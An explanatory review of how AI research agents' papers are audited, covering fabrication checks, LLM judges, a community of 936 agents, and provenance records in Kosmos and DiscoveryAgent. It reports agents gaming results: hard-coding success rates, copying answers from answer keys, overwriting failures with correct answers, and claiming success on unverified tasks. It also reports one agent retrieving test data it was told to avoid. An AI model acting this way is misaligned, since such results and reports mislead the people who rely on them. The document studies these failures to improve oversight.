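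Claude Opus 5.5, an LLM given the same evidence, had the opposite weakness. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. On claims not used to tune the checker, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were supported. It would be sensible to accept numbers on which both methods agree in this way and have people check the rest, starting with those that neither method could trace to the evidence.

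The checker finished checking 102 papers, three of which contained no suitable numbers, and ran out of time or storage on nearly all the others. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (based on just four papers) and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Opus 5.5 was unusual in doing well on integrity even though the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The LLM judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked the headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly, and missed problems elsewhere in the paper. If so, even a paper that passes the integrity check may contain many numbers that nobody can trace.

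A certified number can still come from a bad experiment, but misattribution should be fairly easy to prevent if agents insert results into the paper directly from the files or use systems that record provenance as they run.

### A wider definition of fabrication

At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues presented *FabScore*, an automatic check that defines fabrication much more broadly. It counts any mismatch between the method in the paper and the code, or between the reported results and what the code produces. A coding agent lists a paper's numerical results and figures, reads the code and runs it where necessary. Of the 6,978 numerical results and figures in 144 AI-generated papers, it verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

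Many of these would not count as fabrication in the narrower sense. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,479 fabricated claims by cause. Simulated or hard-coded values had replaced part of a real experiment in about 520, and mock data had replaced real data in about 60. These are clear fabrications, but they make up only about 8% of all claims checked. Most of the other claims labeled as fabricated involved wrong formulas, steps that differed from the description, or numbers that conflicted with the logs, which could include misattribution.

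In one of the clear cases, a paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of trials that reached a goal. The code set the success rate to 0.85 and added random noise instead of measuring it. Rerunning the code would produce roughly the same figure, so a checker has to read the code to find the problem.

Agents4Science was a 2025 conference at which AI systems were the main authors, with some human involvement. Of 27 accepted papers with available code, 16 (59.3%) contained at least one fabricated claim by this definition, as did 22 of 27 rejected ones. The conference's AI reviewers, who relied mostly on the text, had flagged only 14% of the fabricated claims. These 38 papers account for 1,027 of the 1,479 fabricated claims, an average of 27 each. One faulty script can make every number in a long table wrong, so the 21.2% figure reflects a few dozen bad papers more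 than the typical paper. FARS, the newest system tested, had fabricated claims in three of its 30 papers, and they made up 0.4% of its claims.

The rate also depends on which coding agent does the checking. On 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Claude Code reported, a precision of 98.6%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was less precise but found almost twice as many real fabrications: experts confirmed 270 of the 337 it reported. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the main study because they wanted few false accusations. Since Claude Code missed many fabrications that Codex found, the true rate by their definition is probably well above 21.2%.

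Other tests define fabrication differently. According to Lee and colleagues, MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of agents on open-ended machine-learning research, found "fabricated or invalidated" results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) counts it as fabrication if an agent tunes its model on test labels without saying so, even though every reported number may be real. Treating 80%, 21% and 8% as a trend would therefore mostly mean comparing definitions.

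### A second judge

The integrity scores in *Into the Unknown* depend on a single LLM judge, which was also the top-scoring agent. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with the opinions of the scientists, who each read three anonymous papers on their own problem. On whether a paper had achieved its goal, the judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms. This shows that the judge detected what the scientists disliked, but it is little evidence of whether the judge would recognise a paper they would accept, because the 41 comments were all criticisms and the judge had failed every paper. The comparison also doesn't test the integrity verdicts, most of which depend on files rather than on the paper alone.

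Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Their verdicts differed on eight papers. Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

| Developer of the agents | Integrity criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity criteria failed, Opus 5.5 as judge |
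|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Favouritism is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's agents did best, since they also did so with a judge from Anthropic and with the claim-to-evidence checker, which uses no language model. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which might indicate bias, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance.

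The number of passes is much less certain than the ranking. Opus 5.5 passed seven of the 24 sampled papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and five of the six that GPT-6 Astra had passed. That is twice as many passes in the sample, but the original 21 can't simply be doubled because the sample deliberately included many of the papers that had passed. If Opus 5.5 passed the same share of each group across the whole set, about 50 of the 135 papers would pass. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but most of the papers would still fail.

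Some of the disagreement may also be noise. When Lee and colleagues had Opus 5.5 grade 52 papers four times each, its integrity verdict changed at least once for 31% of them, compared with 13% for GPT-6 Astra. Strict grading makes verdicts less stable, since a different grade on one criterion can reverse the verdict on the whole paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real differences in judgment, because Opus 5.5 gave nearly identical verdicts when it graded a paper more than once, but they repeated the grading for only four papers. Noise alone would not obviously make one judge so much more lenient. Nobody has had human experts settle the 438 criteria on which the two judges differed, so it is unknown which judge is more accurate.

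## Nine hundred agents that reviewed one another's work

*Into the Unknown* used one LLM judge to grade every paper. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, posted on 19 November, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) let agents check one another instead. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, refereed drafts and founded a journal. The agents were good at checking numbers against files and claims against code, but much worse at judging a paper from its text or working out what a correct number meant.

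### How the agents worked

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People provided hardware and budgets and chose the research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they opened themselves. The manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are public, so outsiders can check far more than they could in the dispute over Claude's enzyme system. However, the chat logs would not necessarily show whether a person had quietly fixed a bug.

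The agents' topics ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026), a report for the Israeli science site Hayadan. In most experiments, the agents trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so other agents could check a result by running code.

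Each study came with its code, its raw data and a record linking every number in the paper to the experimental output it came from. Together these records form a ledger of 1.92 million numbers, about 2,050 per study. The ledger gives each number's source directly, whereas the claim-to-evidence checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues had to infer it by comparing words.

### What the agents put right

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. This is encouraging, but it also means that agents announced results before checking them, and nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed.

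Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The agents in Epoch's test repeated experiments until the results looked good, and agents have less reason to do that when negative results earn equal credit.

Some agents also audited others' work by recomputing headline findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. That is a good sign, given how quickly the agents produced so many numbers. But if a faulty script wrote those files, the recomputed number will match the paper and still be wrong.

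An episode at the agents' journal shows how this can happen. One laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research* in the final week, and it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. Its referees normally read only the text. When a shortage of credit for running the models interrupted their work, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting papers instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in each of them:

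- In one paper, the program that was meant to verify answers took them from the answer key.
- Another paper was about a model discovering certain functions, but the prompt had already given the model those functions.
- In the remaining paper, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The last of these papers would probably have passed an audit of its saved files, because the script had written the correct answers into them.

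The editor warned the other agents. A hundred seconds later, one of them checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Three papers from one queue can't show how common such faults were in the other studies, but agents found these faults very quickly once they opened the code.

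### Reading the text and running the code

In a direct test of text-only review at the same journal, referees received 16 flawed drafts and the corrected version of each. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions, even though those openly stated the limitation. The agent editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

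An objection from these referees therefore gave the editor almost no information about whether a paper was flawed. If half of all submissions are flawed, the chance that a paper with an objection is flawed is 11/(11 + 10), or 52%, barely above the initial 50%. Referees who treat admitted and hidden weaknesses alike also give authors little reason to admit any, though an admitted weakness can still be a good reason to reject a paper.

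A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running the scripts on the deposited data. For example, if a referee suspects that a few easy questions explain a high score, a script can remove those questions and recalculate the score.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
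| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Criticisms that the referees labeled major were about two and a half times as likely to overturn a conclusion as those they labeled minor. Yet half of the major ones did not, and an editor who ignored the minor ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that did. A criticism that doesn't overturn the main conclusion may still be right about something else in the paper. The scripts replaced the referees' opinion of how much a flaw mattered with a measurement.

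*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on text alone. It concludes that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", and that reviewers who also examined the files behind a paper uncovered three kinds of failure. King and Worthington (2026), however, found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Both findings can be true, because a review can be thorough and helpful about the text without revealing that a script overwrites failures.

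Running the code was practical here because the experiments were small computations. In a wet lab, a script can repeat the analysis of the measurements, but resolving a doubt about the sample itself may require a new experiment, as with some of the A-Lab's powders.

### Blind spots that agents share

Journals use several referees because one may notice what another misses. The text-only referees missed the flaw in 5 of 16 drafts, or 31%. If three such referees made their mistakes independently, all three would miss a flaw only 0.31³, or 3%, of the time. If they all missed the same flaws, the figure would still be 31%. Many of the 936 agents ran on models from the same families, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots.

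Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

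Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

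All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, there would have been less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models disagreed with most people. Classifying sentences is also much simpler than refereeing a paper. But Kohli found similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a task in which models chose the better of two answers.

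An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies, and some projects do. MoltJournal, another experimental journal for agents, draws its review panels from different model families where possible, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. This may help less than hoped, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

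*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a different precaution. In its community of about ten thousand agents, the sceptics who try to refute a result never exchange messages with the agents who produced it. This keeps those agents from persuading the sceptics to accept the result, but a sceptic built on the same model may still find the same bad argument convincing.

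Checking work by running code is less vulnerable to this problem, because a script's output does not depend on whether the referee and author were trained on the same text. But an agent still has to decide which script to write, so a flaw that no agent thinks of will go untested.

### Null results as proof of no effect

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant effect. The agents' community published many null results and often misread them.

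Suppose an agent tests whether a new prompt helps a model solve maths problems. In the long run, the model solves 50% of problems with the old prompt and 60% with the new one, which is a useful gain. The agent doesn't know this and tries each prompt on 50 problems. Chance affects both scores, and the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 percentage points. To be significant at the usual 0.05 level, the difference has to be about twice that, or 19 points. With a true gain of 10 points, only about 17% of such experiments will reach that level. The other 83% will find nothing significant, and an agent that then writes "the new prompt has no effect" will be wrong every time. It would need nearly 400 problems per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

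Suppose the model solves 26 of 50 problems with the old prompt and 28 of 50 with the new one. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from 16 percentage points worse to 24 better. The experiment was too small to tell whether the prompt matters. To show that the prompt makes no important difference, the agent should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say five points, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to lie within five points of zero.

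Ahmad and colleagues found 552 abstracts with null results, and in about 375 of them (68%), the agents treated the lack of significance as proof of no effect. Human researchers often make this mistake too, so the figure does not show that agents are worse at statistics than people. The mistake matters in a community that gives full credit for negative results, because an agent that reads "no effect" in an abstract may drop a good idea. The ledger can't catch it, since every number in such an abstract can be correct. Even the withdrawn paper's 64.6% means only that the experiment did not show that its method works, not that the method fails.

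In another case, agents mistook thousands of rate-limit errors, which a model provider returns when it receives too many requests, for a "collapse" of self-improvement and plotted them as one. The journal also flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the journal's text-only referees readily objected to drafts that had already been corrected.

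### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also get a valid result but explain it wrongly. *Position* (Eulig, 2026), a paper for an AI-for-science workshop at the ICML conference, tested this with a simulated light detector embedded in ice. Coding agents had to determine whether the light's arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its track that sends light toward the detector produces a sharp early burst, followed by a few later photons. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of light that arrives within one nanosecond of the first photon is therefore larger for muons, which makes it a good way to tell the two apart.

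Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, could choose their own measure. Three calculated the share of light that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, but in the opposite direction, which the agents explained by saying that electrons concentrate their light at the start.

| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
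| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Share within 1 nanosecond of the first photon | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The explanation was false, because the agents' measure depended on the number of photons. Suppose 100 photons arrive evenly over 10 nanoseconds, so that a quarter of them arrive in the first quarter of the event. If one more photon arrives at 50 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 12.5 nanoseconds and contains 100 of the 101 photons, even though the light is no more concentrated at the start. At 10 metres, an electron event produced about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a very late one. At 25 metres, both kinds produced only about four photons, and the difference disappeared.

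A rerun at 10 metres would have confirmed the agents' numbers, but their explanation would have misled anyone who used it to design a detector for other distances.

Eulig found that in seven of 28 attempts, the result looked right but had a wrong explanation. These were four of the 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of the eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference's abstract of *Position* gives eight, but in the full paper Eulig counts the eighth as an ordinary failure because the agent claimed near-complete separation when its own data showed little better than chance.

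The agents did well when the task was more specific. All five agents given the formula for the good measure applied it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres. Another five were given a background note with a false claim about the physics, and all of them rejected the claim on the evidence. But this did not guarantee that an agent would check its own arguments. One of these five then defended its choice of measure by saying that muon light spreads over 10–15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.7.

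Eulig suggests turning the agent's explanation into a prediction for conditions the agent did not use, and testing that prediction. This takes at most one more run of the simulation, and it exposed four of the seven cases. The other three required a comparison with the good measure, which nobody would have in a real discovery. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the attempts, so their perfect score here does not show how many errors they would catch elsewhere. The study is also small, with one simulation, older models and one person classifying the attempts, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

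### The comparison with human papers

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the 936 agents had produced more rigorous research than humans, but with far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour comes from a blinded comparison in which two Gemini models used a ten-point scale to score 202 agent studies and matching human preprints from the same months.

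| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims that fit the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, where they followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with the agents' own null results, this does not prove that the two groups of papers were equally good. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the first laboratory's procedure than for research agents in general.

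The scores are also doubtful because the Gemini judges read only the text. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 set-ups of text-only judges with word-scrambled text, and all of them failed this simple sanity check. A judge with this weakness may respond more to vocabulary and tone than to the argument, which could explain why agents got their highest marks for claims that fit the evidence, even though they misread most of their null results. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings to AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. LLM judges and other automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists.

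The evidence on novelty is stronger because it does not rest only on scores. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. They also found a fix that beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies.

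Part of this gap comes from the choice of papers. Conferences reject most weak or unoriginal submissions and tend to prefer methods that work, whereas the agents' studies were not filtered this way and earned as much credit for a negative result. A fairer comparison would include the human papers that the conferences rejected. Selection probably does not explain the whole gap, since the agents mostly diagnosed problems in test set-ups they had built themselves, without proposing solutions. In separate trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of trying other ideas.

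## Research records built so that outsiders can audit them

The ledger kept by the 936 agents ties each number to the file it came from. Two systems keep records that also help a reader find out why an agent ran an analysis, what else it tried and whether its conclusion follows. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, links every statement in its reports to code or a published paper. DiscoveryAgent, built by a team mostly at Stanford University, saves the state of the whole project after every step so that another agent can search it.

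### A source for every statement

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question. For up to 12 hours, it sends agents to analyse the data or search the literature, and it uses summaries of their findings to plan the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final report cites either a publication or a Jupyter notebook, a document containing code and its output.

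To measure accuracy, the team had expert scientists mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Type of statement | How the experts checked it | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Searched for published evidence | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
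| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The test was also lenient, because the experts had to assume the findings behind each interpretation were correct. In one refuted case, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a membrane lipid in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos presented this as an adaptation to cold, although untreated mice were in between at 30.6%. A reader could use a link to the notebook to confirm all three percentages, but this would not show that the difference matters.

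The experts did not see the linked code or papers, so the study measures how accurate Kosmos is, not whether the links make checking easier. Each account of a discovery contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy about five would be wrong, and a reader would not know which.

A link to a notebook also does not show how many other results the agent looked at. For a DNA variant that protects against type 2 diabetes, Kosmos searched several databases to see whether nearby genes tend to be targets of any of 12 regulatory proteins. It reported one significant match, for the protein ATF3 (p = 0.042). Another match for ATF3 had a p-value of 0.31. Correcting for just these two tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.025, and the reported match would miss it unless 0.042 is already a corrected value. Mitchener and colleagues found independent evidence that one of the nearby genes affects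 diabetes risk, but it does not involve ATF3.

### What DiscoveryAgent saves

DiscoveryAgent works in rounds. In each round, a director agent tests one hypothesis by sending queries to other agents, which write code or search the literature and report back. Between rounds, a scientist can choose, rewrite or replace the next hypothesis. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe two records that the system keeps as it works:

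- After every query, it saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the draft report and the settings. For each round, it also saves the chosen hypothesis and the candidates that the scientist passed over.
- Git, a program that keeps past versions of files, stores the code, data and figures. Each version carries the number of the round and query that produced it.

An audit agent is a separate coding agent that searches these records to answer questions such as which script produced a figure or why the director ordered an analysis. It can normally only read them. When a scientist wants to reproduce a result or extend an analysis, the audit agent can also run code, but it writes to a separate folder so that nobody confuses its output with the original work.

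### Fifty claims from each of three systems

Queen and colleagues compared the records of DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a plain coding agent after all three had worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25, for example by inflating a number, deleting a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. They did this five times per system with different selections of claims. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to pick out the altered claims.

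The researchers scored the auditor with a measure called F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of altered claims the auditor caught, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of sound claims it flagged. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 altered claims and flags one sound claim scores 48/50, or 0.96.

With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor scored 0.965. It did worse with the records of the other two systems, and weaker auditing models lost more accuracy on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's. With the reports alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that caught four of the 25 altered claims and raised no false alarms would score 0.28, so the auditor probably missed most of them. Logs also improved detection in Luo and colleagues' test, but by less.

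The misses suggest that a record's organisation matters as well as its contents. The coding agent's report originally included a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it, which tends to inflate scores. The researchers deleted the warning, and all three auditors that checked this claim failed to notice. The evidence was still in the files, but it was scattered across separate experiments. In the Kosmos report, the researchers raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors caught the change. The summary the auditors consulted pointed to another file, which held the true value.

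This test measures whether a report matches its record. If the original analysis was wrong but the report described it faithfully, the right answer was still "supported". Half of the test's claims were false, so as with Luo and colleagues' judge, flags would be less reliable in ordinary use, when false claims are rarer. In a report with two false claims out of 50, an auditor that catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones will raise about as many false alarms as correct flags. The team that built DiscoveryAgent also designed the test, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat it on another task.

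### How scientists used the audit agents

In a small trial, Queen and colleagues planted 36 errors in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to review it. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full record and an audit agent. Reviewers with the record and audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for those without.

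The reviewers without an audit agent were not allowed to use any AI tools, so the trial does not separate the value of the record from the value of having an AI assistant. Even the reviewers with the agent found only about 10% of the planted errors. Of their 33 findings, 19 matched no planted error and could be either real flaws or false alarms. In one session the audit agent wrongly reported a statistical inconsistency and withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

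The record also helped the team recover from an error that nobody had planted. In a project on how mutations affect proteins, an audit agent traced some stored predictions back to a download of test data that the team had told DiscoveryAgent to avoid. Because the audit identified the round in which this happened, the team did not have to discard the earlier work. It restored the project as it stood after round 5, blocked the websites that held the data and continued from there. Later audits found no further access. Kosmos had also retrieved test labels and scores from the internet, so the team excluded it from the protein comparison.

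Three scientists used DiscoveryAgent on questions in their own fields. An astronomer had it try 190 versions of a model that estimates galaxy distances, and consulted audit agents between rounds when a result needed a closer look. An economist relied more on the audit agents. DiscoveryAgent kept trying to infer causes from survey data that the economist wanted only to describe, so the economist corrected it between rounds and had audit agents reproduce and extend the useful parts. One result was that the median home insurance premium in Florida rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023.

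### What a complete record would contain

A reproducibility norm for research agents could require a complete run log, the random seeds and software environment, a list of every comparison tried, a primary comparison fixed before anyone sees the data, and a recomputation that the agent does not control. Each requirement would catch a different kind of failure, as one of the refuted Kosmos statements illustrates.

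The statement was that, in five mice that researchers had kept warm, higher levels of carnosine (a small molecule found in the brain) correlated very strongly and significantly with a lower share of polyunsaturated fats in a membrane lipid. The expert who checked it found that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice. With the correct values, the correlation was weak and its p-value was about 0.3.

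The expert's new analysis revealed this error. The expert wrote it from the original dataset, independently of the agent and without having seen the notebook. Rerunning the notebook would probably have repeated the mix-up.

The same statement could have been wrong for other reasons. Suppose the agent had deleted data from a sixth mouse because they didn't fit the pattern. If the agent published only the remaining data, a recomputation would match the paper, but the complete run log would show the deletion.

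Seeds matter if the p-value came from a method that uses chance. For example, the agent might shuffle the carnosine values 100 times and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong. If the exact p-value is 0.06, about 28% of seeds will produce a figure below 0.05. A checker who has the seed and the software versions can reproduce the reported figure, then try other seeds to see whether they give similar figures. For an agent, the environment also includes the model version and the prompts. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the formatting of a prompt changed a model's score by up to 76 points.

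A list of comparisons would show whether the agent had searched many pairs of substances for a striking result. With five mice, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be significant in a single test, and stronger than about 0.99 after correction for 60 tests. The run log also contains these comparisons, but a reader would have to find and count them among thousands of lines of code.

Preregistration fixes the primary comparison. Researchers deposit a dated plan that they cannot later change. The plan names the hypothesis, the groups, the measurement, the statistical test and the rules for leaving data out. The mouse project asked how cooling protects the brain, so its plan would probably have named a comparison involving the cooled mice. A correlation found only in the warm mice could still appear in the paper, but as an exploratory finding to test on new animals.

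A date on the plan is not enough for an agent, because it could analyse the data in minutes and then write a plan that predicts the result. Someone else has to hold the data until the agent has filed the plan. Queen and colleagues did something similar for their star and protein models by fixing the test data and metrics in advance and keeping the test data out of the agent's workspace. Someone also has to restrict the agent's internet access, as the download showed.

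DiscoveryAgent also saves each hypothesis before the round that tests it, but by then the scientist has usually seen earlier results from the same data. Definitions can also change during a project. The astronomer's project first counted a galaxy as nearby if its redshift, a measure of distance, was below 0.03, but the final evaluation used 0.05. The paper discloses this change, but a preregistered plan would also have required reporting the result at the original cut-off.

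### What released systems leave out

Most released systems fall well short of such a norm, and most withhold their seeds and traces. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that 29% had not published their prompts and a third did not disclose how they had selected the results they reported. The survey recorded which files were public but did not test whether the code ran, so the share of systems that an outsider could rerun may be lower than the public files suggest.

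Independent checks are rarer. Nine of the systems used their results to decide what to do next, but an outside measurement guided that decision in only one, a materials platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents. The survey also cites an audit of well-known agent benchmarks whose papers disclosed almost nothing about the cost of their runs. Research records should include cost because an agent can outperform another simply by making more attempts.

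Records can also leave out choices that people made. In a Kosmos project on Alzheimer's disease, the researchers preferred the findings from cycle 8 to those from cycle 35. They rewrote the titles and summaries by hand, then generated a final report from these and the analyses of all 35 cycles. They describe this in their methods, but a reader who only followed the links in the report might not learn of it. They also mention that preliminary runs for three of their seven discoveries gave different results when they prepared the data differently, but they do not show those results.

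### Objections to fuller records

The Kosmos team estimates that an expert would need about four months to repeat all the analyses in a typical run and read all the papers, which would cancel out the time saved. But a reader who doubts one discovery needs to check only the eight or nine pieces of agent work behind it, which would take about 17 hours at the team's assumed two hours per analysis. Audit agents can shorten the search, and simple programs such as the claim-to-evidence checker can trace many of the numbers. Both miss errors, so a person should still check the claims on which the conclusion depends.

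Cost is a more serious problem for recomputation than for logging, because a run produces most of its log anyway, while repeating an experiment can cost as much as doing it the first time. Journals could ask for the complete log in every case but for a recomputation of only the primary comparison. If that comparison took thousands of hours of computing, the funder or the company that built the agent would have to pay for the recomputation, since a volunteer reviewer could not reasonably be expected to.

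Some data, such as medical records, cannot be made public. Other data may only be delayed. When the Kosmos paper came out, the data for two of its seven discoveries were not yet available because the scientists who had collected them were still preparing their own publications. An approved outsider could recompute the results on the data holder's computers and publish only the outcome, much as DiscoveryAgent's audit agents work on a copy they cannot alter. The logs would also need screening, since an agent may print patients' details while it works. Everyone else would have to trust the outsider, which gives less assurance than open data but more than trusting only the authors.

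A log may also misrepresent what the agent did or why. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims passed verification, so its written explanations would have been poor evidence. Software that the agent cannot edit should record the commands, files and outputs, and auditors should judge the work by those records. DiscoveryAgent's coding agent, for instance, gives the director only a summary of each analysis, so an auditor should compare that summary with the saved code and results. This can show that an agent deleted a mouse from the data, but not necessarily why.

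A record can be complete and accurate even when the experiment is badly designed. A computational biologist used DiscoveryAgent to study genes involved in autoimmune disease, and in one round the agent had to identify families of related genes. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" became one family, although many are unrelated. The saved code recorded this exactly, and rerunning it would have given the same result. An audit after the project found the mistake, which undermined the round's conclusion.

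The same project found that "relay genes", which many genes regulate and which regulate many others in turn, were unusually likely to be potential drug targets. Scientists have studied some genes far more than others, and well-studied genes collect more annotations of every kind, but DiscoveryAgent did not account for this. When the researchers used audit agents to adjust for it, the pattern weakened, and only the association with small-molecule drugs remained. The record made the adjustment easy, but someone first had to recognise that it was necessary.

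## AI-written papers before human peer reviewers

Peer reviewers seldom get records as full as DiscoveryAgent's. They usually read a manuscript and score it. Several teams have submitted AI-written papers to peer review to see how they fare. The best-known case involves The AI Scientist v2. Luo and colleagues later documented that this system tended to choose experiments by their test scores.

### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

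In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three AI-written papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. ICLR's workshops accept less finished work than its main programme. This one, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, studies the limits of deep learning and welcomes negative results. The conference's leaders, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board had all agreed to the experiment.

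Sakana AI's team gave The AI Scientist v2 only the workshop's theme. The system proposed the ideas, wrote and ran the code, and wrote every word of the papers. But people chose among its outputs at each stage, keeping ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and did what the idea required, and manuscripts with correct formatting. The team submitted the three papers it thought were best, according to the Tokyo company's own account, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025).

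The reviewers knew that 3 of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They scored one of these papers 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept and 7 an accept. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions, while the other two AI papers scored below the threshold.

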